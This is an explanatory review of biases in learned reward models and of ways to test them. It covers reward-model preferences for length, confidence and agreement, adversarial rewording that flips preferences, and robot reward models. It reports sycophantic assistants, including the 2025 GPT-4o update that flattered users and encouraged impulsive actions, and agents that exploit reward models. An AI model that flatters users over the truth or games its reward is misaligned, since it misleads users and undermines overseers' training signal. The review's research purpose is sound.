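Complete answers usually take more words than incomplete ones, so length can predict approval even among people who don't care about it, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) documented reward models that often gave long answers high scores whether or not they were more helpful. Formatting can also predict approval. If the better of two chatbots uses more bold type, bold type will predict people's choices between them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such cues by counting characters, paragraph breaks, bold marks and exclamation marks, and by calculating the share of an answer's words that also occur in the question.

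People who know an answer tend to state it directly, so confident answers are often correct. Answers that agree with the user are often correct too, because users are often right, but people may also choose these answers because they enjoy being agreed with. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found that reward models often preferred answers that agreed with the user over correct ones.

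Length is a spurious cue if people gain nothing when a correct answer is padded with repetition. But longer answers often contain useful detail, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that simply dividing features into relevant and spurious will therefore tend to classify length as relevant.

Agreement is harder to classify as spurious or not, because people's choices may depend on it even when everything else is equal. Someone who shares a poem may want encouragement, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the truth, and would take back their choice on learning that the agreeable answer was wrong. A comparison records both choices the same way, so we can't tell from the labels alone which kind of approval the reward model has learned.

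Replacing human labellers with an AI judge may not remove the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the choices of Google's language model Gemma, which judged answers by the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for named qualities, so the weight on each quality was visible. Sycophancy had a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. That weight may instead reflect a preference for other qualities that sycophantic answers share, such as warmth, which the named scores captured badly.

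### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Four were recent models from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) that scored near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The fifth was an older model based on the DeBERTa network.

The researchers tested for length bias with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding the correct answer should not change how often a model chooses it over the incorrect one. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the unpadded answers, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. By contrast, padding made several of the newer models more likely to choose the incorrect answer.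 Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

These newer models do not always penalise length. On RewardBench 2's varied prompts, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and still 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised padding in mathematics. Some of this correlation may be justified, because longer answers can be better and some questions call for more detail. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

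To test for a bias towards confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. A direct correct answer is arguably more useful than a hedged one, so a small penalty for hedging is reasonable, but this penalty was often large enough to rank a wrong answer above the correct one.

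In a related test, the researchers attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer high confidence on the questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the confidence level each model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer.

The sycophancy test used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, and added a suggestion from the user to each. The model should favour agreement with the suggestion if and only if the suggestion is correct.

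| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion | Confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |

Even the best model favoured the user's mistake in about a quarter of the cases where it had previously chosen the correct answer. The DeBERTa model agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often, which may reflect weak knowledge more than sycophancy, since some of its earlier correct answers were probably due to chance.

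Fein and colleagues also found two little-studied biases in reward models. Accuracy varied by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared in a list. The reward models also gave higher or lower scores to answers written in the style of particular language models. The researchers measured this by calculating how predictable an answer was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlating the result with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. A reward model could acquire this bias if its training data contained many good answers from one family of models.

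These tests isolate each cue well, but they do so mostly by using questions with one correct answer. They therefore give a less reliable estimate of how much the same cues matter when someone asks for advice or a story, where it is hard to check which answer deserved the higher score.

### Rewording that reverses a preference

Another way to find spurious cues is to change an answer's wording but not its meaning, and see whether the reward model's preference changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests four reward models this way on pairs of answers to harmful requests and factual questions. The researchers started with pairs the model had ordered correctly. In one test, they found the words that most affected each score and had GPT-4o replace them with near-synonyms, repeating this until the preference reversed. In another, they added a warning that the better answer might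 be harmful or misleading, and a sentence calling the worse answer helpful and safe.

Both methods produced reversals in all four models, including two of the strongest available and one trained specifically for safety. The rewording results show that such reversals exist, but not how often ordinary rewording would cause them, because the researchers searched for wording that caused reversals. The added sentences are a less convincing test of spurious cues, because a person might reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning, even if the rest was unchanged.

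The researchers then looked for traces of the reversals inside the networks. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For the pairs about harmful requests, a classifier that used the original activity distinguished reworded pairs from untouched ones with 51–56% accuracy, barely better than chance. With the sparse features, its accuracy rose to 92–95%. This suggests that the reversals involve a recognisable set of features rather than random noise in the scores. However, GPT-4o wrote the altered answers but not the original ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

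A small correction based on the same features restored the right order in 81–100% of the pairs with added sentences, but in only 21–65% of the reworded pairs about harmful requests and 52–82% of those about factual questions. Reliance on a stock phrase is apparently easy to correct, while reliance on word choice is spread across many features and harder to remove.

### How training turns a slight bias into a habit

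A biased reward model does not automatically produce a biased assistant. The effect depends on how strongly training pursues the reward and on how the assistant behaved beforehand. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this using the standard objective for language models given earlier, in which $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal solution to that objective is

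$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose an assistant endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every answer that endorses the belief 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects it. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, endorsement rises from 20% to 29%. With a weaker KL penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 65%. An assistant that started at 1% would reach only 7% under the same weak penalty. A model that reliably answers correctly before this training is therefore much less affected by the same biased reward.

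In practice, scores vary among answers of each kind, so a few agreeable answers with very high scores can come to dominate when the penalty is weak, even if corrective answers score higher on average. A test of average scores could therefore miss the problem. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on a non-trivial share of benchmark prompts, and that the difference in reward predicted which way the assistant's behaviour shifted.

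The penalty makes language models less exposed than Tien and colleagues' robots, which could move in any way that raised their score. Lamparth and colleagues showed how much this can matter by training a small Llama model for 600 steps on the rewards of Skywork-Llama-8B, which had favoured confident answers in Fein and colleagues' tests. The small model's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels. The researchers then subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and the small model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

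Lamparth and colleagues explain that the length penalty redirected training towards confidence, another cue that the reward model favoured. The results fit this explanation, but shorter answers also leave less room for caveats and reasoning, which could account for part of the change. Either way, the bias towards confidence became a problem only after the researchers tried to correct the bias towards length.

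According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model did well in standard tests and trial users liked it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the ratings.

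The second case is a customised version of ChatGPT with a "Nerdy" personality, whose playful style OpenAI trained using a special reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Creature metaphors can be playful, but nobody had asked for goblins in particular. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

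OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit also spread to responses without that personality. Some of the model's own outputs had entered later training data, which probably reinforced the habit. A customised reward can therefore affect users who never chose the customisation. OpenAI does not say whether it fitted the Nerdy reward to human comparisons, so this fault may have a different origin from faults in rewards learned from human preferences.

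### When users judge answers to their own questions

Another weakness of thumbs-up ratings, and of many comparisons collected from chatbot users, is that the person who judges the answer also wrote the question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a trait of the user can then influence both the question and the judgement. Medical experts, for example, are more likely to ask about specialised topics and also more likely to prefer technical answers. The user's expertise is a confounder, like the pedestrian in the brake-light example. A reward model that is given the question but no information about the user may learn to favour technical answers on specialised topics, whoever is asking.

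Suppose 100 experts and 100 lay users each ask one question and choose between a technical and a plain answer. Experts choose the technical answer 90% of the time and lay users 20% of the time, whatever the question. But experts mostly ask specialist questions, and lay users mostly ask everyday ones.

| Type of question | Asked by experts | Asked by lay users | Technical answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
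| Specialist | 90 | 10 | 83% |
| Everyday | 10 | 90 | 27% |

By assumption, the type of question affects nobody's choice, yet it seems to make a large difference. If the researchers had assigned questions to people at random, people would have preferred the technical answer 55% of the time for both types. A patient who asks a specialist question about a new diagnosis has a 20% chance of preferring the technical answer, but the reward model predicts 83% because its estimate reflects the preferences of the people who usually ask such questions.

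The model still predicts accurately on average as long as the same people keep asking the same kinds of question, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal the mistake. The mistake harms users who ask questions that are unusual for their group, and the harm grows if the mix of users changes. Some questions also call for different answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. Data like those in the table can't distinguish the effect of the type of question from a difference between users.

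Labelling which users are experts would help the reward model, but only 10 of the 200 comparisons show what lay users want from answers to specialist questions. If there were none, the model would have to extrapolate, as in the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness described earlier. Assigning questions at random would supply more of these comparisons, but people would then have to judge answers to questions they would never have asked. Neither measure helps if the aim is to serve each kind of user differently but the data doesn't record the relevant trait. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from their background or past conversations.

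Training a reward model on one person's choices removes differences between users but not between occasions. Someone may ask about programming at work, where they are in a hurry, and about cooking at home, where they are not. A personal reward model could learn that they like short answers about programming, when they actually like short answers at work.

### Pretrained reward models for robots

Many robot reward models are now built from *vision-language models*, networks trained on large collections of images and text. They take a video of a robot and its instructions, and score how well it is doing. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) tested a range of these models and found that none did well on all tasks. They then trained their own to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5. In training on a real robot, their 8-billion-parameter model led to better policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER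 1.5, but human-provided rewards worked better than either.

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with human preference ratings on 1,000 test items. The 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had a rank correlation with people of 0.38 when it scored items one at a time and 0.49 when it compared two, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's own model, trained on both ratings and comparisons, reached 0.42 and 0.55. RoboReward's ratings agreed with its own comparisons on only 57% of pairs, against 72% for the new model, so its preferences depended heavily on whether the researchers had it rate items or compare them.

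Agreement with human judges can be much higher on a narrower task. In *R³* (2026), three vision-language models graded 100 written answers from a model that reasons about robot tasks. They matched the majority of three human judges on 90 to 93 answers. Each human judge matched that majority on 94.7 answers on average, though their own votes helped form it. Checking whether a written answer fits a scene is easier than judging the quality of a movement, so this result does not contradict the weaker agreement found by Wang and colleagues, or by Tian and colleagues in the tool-use tests described earlier.

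Vision-language models have presumably been trained on many examples of accidents and failures from the web. Tian and colleagues tested how well this prepares them to recognise a robot's mistakes by adding examples of failures to the instructions of a reward model based on GPT-5. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding images from real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on harder ones. Marking how far the reward should fall at each moment improved agreement by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. This gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers prepared the examples using people's preferences from the same evaluation tasks. Still, the model could evidently describe a failure in words but could not reliably recognise one on video.

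Missing sensors may contribute to the errors, since cameras can't detect force or touch. But Tian and colleagues note that people judged the same behaviour correctly without that information, so its absence can't explain all of them.

Making a reward model larger sometimes helps. Skywork's two Qwen-based reward models were trained the same way, and the one with 8 billion parameters agreed with wrong suggestions much less often than the one with 0.6 billion (24% against 43%). But the two Llama-based models in the same test differed by even more (31% against 58%), although both had 8 billion parameters, which suggests that their developers trained them differently. Among the robot models, Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model ordered 81% of test pairs correctly, and doubling its size brought no improvement. RoboReward's larger version ordered 65% correctly. Wang and colleagues' model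 had an advantage because the test pairs had the same format as its training data, but the comparison suggests that the right kind of training data can matter more than size.

Examples of failure are much easier to collect for text than for robots. A language model can quickly generate thousands of bad answers, and people can judge them immediately. A robot has to act out each failure in real time and may damage itself or its surroundings. Researchers also often discard recordings of failures because they want successful examples for robots to imitate. A robot reward model can therefore encode broad knowledge of the world even though its training data contain very few of the failures it needs to penalise.

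## How to test a reward model before relying on it

The first test of a reward model is whether it predicts people's choices on comparisons held back from its training. A model that fails needs no further tests, but one that passes may still produce a bad policy, because the held-back comparisons usually share the training data's correlations. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from *generative* reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had accuracies within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's results on other tasks improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

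The table lists further tests in a sensible order. The first two need no policy training, the next three examine a trained policy, and the last is possible only when someone knows the true reward.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure fit on held-out comparisons | A model that learned little or memorised its data | Cues that training and test data share | Comparisons held back from training |
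| 2. Break a suspected correlation | Reliance on that cue | Cues that nobody suspects | New or edited pairs |
| 3. Train a policy and compare it with known good behaviour | Faults that this policy exploits | Loopholes it did not find, and illusions that fool the judges | Policy training, good examples and people's time |
| 4. Read the reward's gradients over time | Inputs that push the score the wrong way | Faults in inputs that nobody can interpret | Access to the network, and inputs with a clear meaning |
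| 5. Estimate distribution shift | How far the policy has moved from the recordings | Whether its new behaviour is good | Recordings from both sources |
| 6. Measure the distance to the true reward | The overall error of the learned reward | Small errors that a policy can exploit | The true reward |

### Four causes of bad behaviour

When an agent behaves badly, the right repair depends on the cause. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four:

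- The reward model does not fit the comparisons.
- The agent does not maximise the learned reward.
- Some of the labels are wrong.
- The judge's aim differs from the true reward.

They separated these causes by elimination. When a program labels clips by the game score, there are no mistakes and no differing aims, so only the first two remain. To check the fit, they compared the training loss with the lowest possible loss. A tie adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the loss, even if the model correctly predicts a 50% chance for each clip. If 40% of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.28.

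In four of the nine games, the loss stayed fairly close to this floor. In Enduro it was more than four times the floor, yet the agents played well. The program recorded a preference even when two clips differed by one point. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes. A high loss is a reason to check which pairs the model gets wrong before rejecting it.

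To study the last two causes, the researchers compared reward models trained on human labels with those trained on the program's labels. They also used their tests with deliberate labelling errors to measure the harm done by mistakes alone. Without such a program, a designer can ask a second person to relabel a sample of pairs. Frequent disagreement suggests mistakes or unclear instructions. If the labels are consistent but favour behaviour the designer does not want, the judges probably have a different aim from the designer.

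Reward misidentification does not fit neatly into this list. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a frozen reward model fitted the program's labels and matched the game score reasonably well on a trained agent's play, but a new agent still exploited it. The remaining tests mainly check for this fault.

### Break a suspected correlation on purpose

Start by writing down how an unbiased model would rank the options. For their test of hedging, Fein and colleagues specified

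$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong}).$$

The next step is to make pairs that differ in the suspected cue and as little else as possible. For their length test, Fein and colleagues had a language model solve each mathematics problem 100 times, picked one correct and one incorrect answer, and had the same model lengthen the correct one. Because one model wrote all three versions, differences in style between models could not explain the result. The last step is to measure accuracy on the original and altered pairs. A clear difference in accuracy indicates that the reward model relies on the cue. Chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 10 percentage points in either direction with 100 altered pairs, and by about 5 with 400.

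For robots, changing the instruction is often easier than changing the video. Lee and Wagenmaker turned successes into failures by pairing recordings of successful episodes with instructions for a different task, and created partial successes by cutting other recordings short. A reward model that mostly scores smooth movement would give the same video a high score under either instruction. *Robometer* (2026), whose reward model later failed at cup stacking, also checks that videos score higher with their own instructions than with those for other tasks.

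This test works only for cues that someone has thought of. A generative reward model also writes reasons for its preferences, and these may mention a cue that nobody suspected. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list.

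Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check the reasons reward models gave for their choices against reference explanations. Depending on the benchmark, the reasons did not match for 37–62% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 20–40% of Qwen3-14B's. So this check distinguished the two models where accuracy had not. However, Gemini also wrote the reference explanations, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini. The reasons a model writes may also differ from what determined its choice.

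### Train a policy and compare it with known good behaviour

To test a reward model, developers can freeze it and train several policies on it from scratch with different random seeds. They can also collect examples of known good behaviour, such as expert demonstrations or recordings of an older policy that people liked. They can then score the new policies' behaviour and the collected examples with the reward model, and ask people which behaviour they prefer without telling them where each example came from.

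| | Reward model scores the new policy higher | Reward model scores the known good behaviour higher |
|---|---|---|
| **People prefer the new policy** | No fault found | The reward model undervalues the new behaviour, but training still worked |
| **People prefer the known good behaviour** | The learned reward is wrong | Policy training probably failed |

Tien and colleagues used the true reward in place of people's judgements. Reacher's spinning arm belongs in the lower left of the table, and Half-Cheetah with the largest dataset belongs in the lower right. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same reward model, because each model has its own arbitrary scale.

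Another useful test is to save versions of the policy during training and have people compare them. If the learned reward keeps rising while people's approval falls, the agent is exploiting the reward model. Tracking simple quantities, such as an answer's length or a joint's speed, can show how it does this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

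Training a policy can take a lot of time and hardware. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one agent for that racing game takes about ten days on a powerful graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Designers who repeatedly adjust a reward after watching the result may also end up with one that works only for a particular algorithm or environment, according to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025).

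*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of robot reward models, points out that even a good result does not prove that the reward is right.

### Read the reward's gradients over time

A *gradient saliency map* shows how the learned reward would change if each input increased slightly. To make one, Tien and colleagues passed a trajectory from the trained policy through the reward network, kept the network's weights fixed, and calculated

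$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_i}$$

for every input $x_i$ at every time step. The result is a grid with one row per input and one column per step. A positive value means that a small increase in the input would raise the reward.

The feeding robot example shows why the map has to show how the gradient changes over time. The gradient of a correct reward with respect to the spoon's position changes sign when the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned reward's gradient stayed positive and nearly constant.

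The gradient alone can make an important input look unimportant, so Tien and colleagues also plotted how much each input varied during the trajectory. On Reacher, the gradients for the two joint speeds were only slightly positive, but the speeds varied so widely that they contributed a lot of reward. The map also showed that the model rewarded increases in one component of the gap to the target, and that it rewarded force at one joint, which it should have penalised.

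These maps explain faults well when each input has a clear meaning. A map over thousands of pixels is much harder to read, and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the situations in the trajectory. The reader also needs some idea of whether the reward should rise or fall as an input increases. Tien and colleagues used the maps to explain policies they already knew were bad, and did not test whether someone could predict a failure from them.

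### Estimate how far the policy has moved

A *discriminator* is a classifier trained to identify which of two sources an example came from. If it can easily separate the policy's behaviour from the reward model's training data, the policy has reached situations that the comparisons hardly cover. Tien and colleagues took 50 trajectories from each source, split them into single steps, and trained a network to identify the source of each step.

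For a step $x$, let $\ell(x)$ be the logarithm of the classifier's odds that $x$ came from the policy. If $q$ is the distribution of the policy's steps and $p$ that of the recorded steps, the estimated shift is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\ell(x)].$$

This approximates the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ plus the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$. The result is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, and about 4.7 if it assigns a probability of about 91% to the right source for every step.

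| Task | Fault introduced | Shift without the fault | Shift with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Food hidden from the reward model | 4.73 | 45.73 |
| Feeding | Noisy labels | 4.73 | 13.19 |
| Itch Scratching | Nuisance inputs included | 8.57 | 18.75 |
| Itch Scratching | No "scratched" input | 8.57 | 15.55 |
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | Noisy labels | 6.76 | 8.86 |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | Noisy labels | 7.37 | 6.74 |
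| Feeding | Nuisance inputs included | 6.99 | 4.73 |

In the first five rows, the faulty reward led the policy further from the recordings. In the last two, the estimated shift was smaller with the fault than without it. One is Reacher with the large dataset, where noisy labels slightly reduced the shift, although Tien and colleagues found that noise generally made policies worse. The other is Feeding, where the shift was smaller with the nuisance inputs. The paper gives no margins of error, so the small differences may be due to chance.

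Very large values are also imprecise. If the classifier's confidence were the same at every step, a value of 45.73 would imply a predicted error rate of about one in nine billion, which 100 trajectories can't establish. We can safely conclude only that the two sets hardly overlap.

No single value of the estimate separates good policies from bad ones, because the recordings contained many random actions and even a skilled policy should differ from them. A designer can calculate the estimate for known good behaviour as a baseline. The classifier can also help choose which steps people should look at, since the steps it most confidently attributes to the policy are those that the comparisons covered least.

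### Measure the distance to the true reward

EPIC, the distance between reward functions introduced earlier, has four steps. Choose a set of situations, remove the effects of potential shaping from both rewards, calculate the correlation $\rho$ between them over those situations, and convert it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

A perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.707 and a perfect negative correlation gives 1. The brackets in the table show approximate correlations calculated from Tien and colleagues' distances.

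| Learned reward | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on data from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Feeding, all causes visible | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

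The larger network's reward was uncorrelated with the true reward in the situations that arose during policy training, so measuring distance only on the recordings would have led to choosing the wrong network. When the food was hidden, however, the recordings alone were enough to reveal the fault.

A high average correlation with the true reward doesn't guarantee that a policy will perform well. In the rows on noisy labels, both rewards had a correlation of about 0.95 or more with the true reward, yet noise combined with nuisance features greatly reduced the policy's performance. A few situations that the reward scores too highly can mislead a policy but may hardly affect a correlation over thousands of steps.

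Someone customising an agent can't normally use EPIC this way, because they have no formula for the true reward. They could try the procedure in a simulator where they choose the true reward themselves, but that would test the method and not the final reward model. They could also fit two reward models to separate sets of comparisons and measure the distance between them. A large distance on the policy's behaviour would mean at least one model is wrong, but a small one would be weak evidence that they're right, since both may have learned the same spurious cue.

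### Use people's rankings in place of the true reward

Muslimani and colleagues propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a reward function with human rankings. People rank some behaviours, the reward function ranks the same ones, and the coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, $Q$ the number on which they disagree, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ the numbers tied only by the reward and only by the person. It runs from −1 to 1.

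Without ties, this coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so 97% accuracy becomes 0.94. It therefore adds little to an ordinary accuracy test, and its usefulness depends on which behaviours people rank. Muslimani and colleagues let people rank whole distributions of outcomes. In their driving example, the reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes in 10% of trips then has an expected reward of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is higher than a parked car's. A person who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. Comparisons between single trips would not have revealed this disagreement.

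In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. This is encouraging, but the study was small and used only one simple test environment.

The Gran Turismo study tested whether the coefficient predicts which of two reward functions will produce the preferred agent. Its predictions were comfortably better than chance only when it was calculated from about 100 comparisons or more. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the coefficient using comparisons drawn from the same 400 they used to check its predictions. Those comparisons came from a vision-language model. In a separate check, the model's choices matched people's 74% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79% of the time.

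### Do offline tests predict the policy's quality?

How to test a reward model depends partly on how strongly the policy will be optimised for the reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Some prompts have several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. For these, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

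One study tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. Scores on a reward-model benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the benchmark helped to identify the weak ones but hardly distinguished the rest. A reward model choosing among 16 ordinary answers scores mostly familiar text, whereas reinforcement learning can move the policy away from such text.

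| Study | Offline measure | Use of the reward model | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score | Choosing the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| Ma and colleagues | Ranking on personal questions | Choosing the best of several answers | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Ranking on personal questions | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy | Reinforcement learning | 0.22–0.38 |
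| Lai and colleagues | Share of choices with the right answer and matching reasons | Reinforcement learning | 0.92–0.96 |
| Lee and Wagenmaker | Error in rating robot episodes | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.83 |

The contrast Lai and colleagues draw between accuracy and reasons depends heavily on RRM-32B, one of only seven reward models they compared. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65–0.81 for accuracy and 0.81–0.92 for the measure that includes reasons. Accuracy therefore ranked the other six models fairly well but did not predict the collapse that RRM-32B caused.

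Lee and Wagenmaker's result is the best evidence that offline tests can work for robots. However, they compared versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, including one with no training on the task, so the differences in quality were large. They also started from policies that had already learned from demonstrations, which gave the agents less reason to explore strange behaviour. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found much weaker correlations on real robots.

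How well a reward model works can also depend on the policy it will train. Some of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench 2 often failed to improve a policy built from a different base model than their own. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and data, instead of using the finished reward model.

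## How to reduce reliance on spurious cues

Researchers can address a faulty reward model by changing the comparisons people make, the inputs the model receives, the information that comes with each choice, or how they train the model and the policy. The right change depends on the cause of the fault. For example, collecting more comparisons won't fix a model that lacks a necessary input, and improving the input does little if the agent's behaviour is now very different from anything people have judged.

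### Comparing the agent's current behaviour

If people keep judging the agent while it trains, they can rate exploitative behaviour poorly as soon as it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 labels at the start and up to 6,300 more over 50 million steps of training. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. But reward hacking persisted only in the runs with a frozen reward model, and they conclude that online feedback is effective at preventing it on Atari.

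A preliminary trial by Tien and colleagues was less encouraging. They fitted a reward model to offline comparisons and trained a policy on it. Then they recorded ten trajectories from that policy, compared these with each other and with the offline recordings, added the new labels to the old ones, and briefly retrained both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds of this, test error was very low but the policy still did badly.

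The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Ibarz and colleagues report that predicted reward did not keep rising while the score fell, which is compatible with an agent that plays poorly for other reasons. Tien and colleagues infer misidentification from a low test error and a poor policy. For this trial, they do not mention checking whether the reward model scored the bad policy above a good one, as they did in their main experiments. Some of the failure could therefore come from policy training.

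The set-ups also differ in ways that could matter:

- *Length of the clips.* Ibarz and colleagues compared clips of 25 steps, so a label pointed to a moment of play. Tien and colleagues compared whole trajectories, which leaves the reward model to work out which part was bad.
- *Starting point.* Tien and colleagues' policy had already trained on a faulty reward before the first correction arrived. On Atari, the reward model and the policy developed together.
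- *Demonstrations.* Most of the Atari agents kept an expert's recordings in memory, and training continued to favour the expert's actions. This would have discouraged strange behaviour.
- *Inputs.* The Atari reward model received only the screen. The robots' reward models also received the actions, which gave the policy more quantities to exploit.

Dilution by old labels is a weaker explanation. If Tien and colleagues started from their largest dataset, the first round added 3,285 comparisons to 52,326, about 6% of the total. But by the last round, comparisons involving new behaviour would have made up about three-quarters of the data.

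Neither study varied these differences one at a time. Christiano and colleagues succeeded on Reacher with short clips and comparisons throughout training, which suggests that the details of the procedure matter more than the type of task. Online feedback is still the most direct remedy for behaviour missing from the early comparisons. But it requires people to be available throughout training, and the finished reward model may not be safe for training a new agent.

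### Choosing more informative comparisons

Even when all the recordings already exist, the designer can choose which ones people compare. Selecting pairs on which several reward models disagree has a mixed record, as described earlier. Ibarz and colleagues also tried it, found it no better than random selection, and dropped it because it slowed the updates to the reward model.

Chen and colleagues instead choose one recording at a time and place it in a ranking. Their method, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), uses a *Bayesian neural network*, which keeps a range of plausible values for each parameter. IMPEC draws ten versions of the network from these ranges and picks the recording whose place in the ranking, once known, would most reduce the differences between them. It then finds that place by collecting comparisons with recordings already in the ranking, or "chain", starting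 near the position the network predicts. Recordings of equal value share a place.

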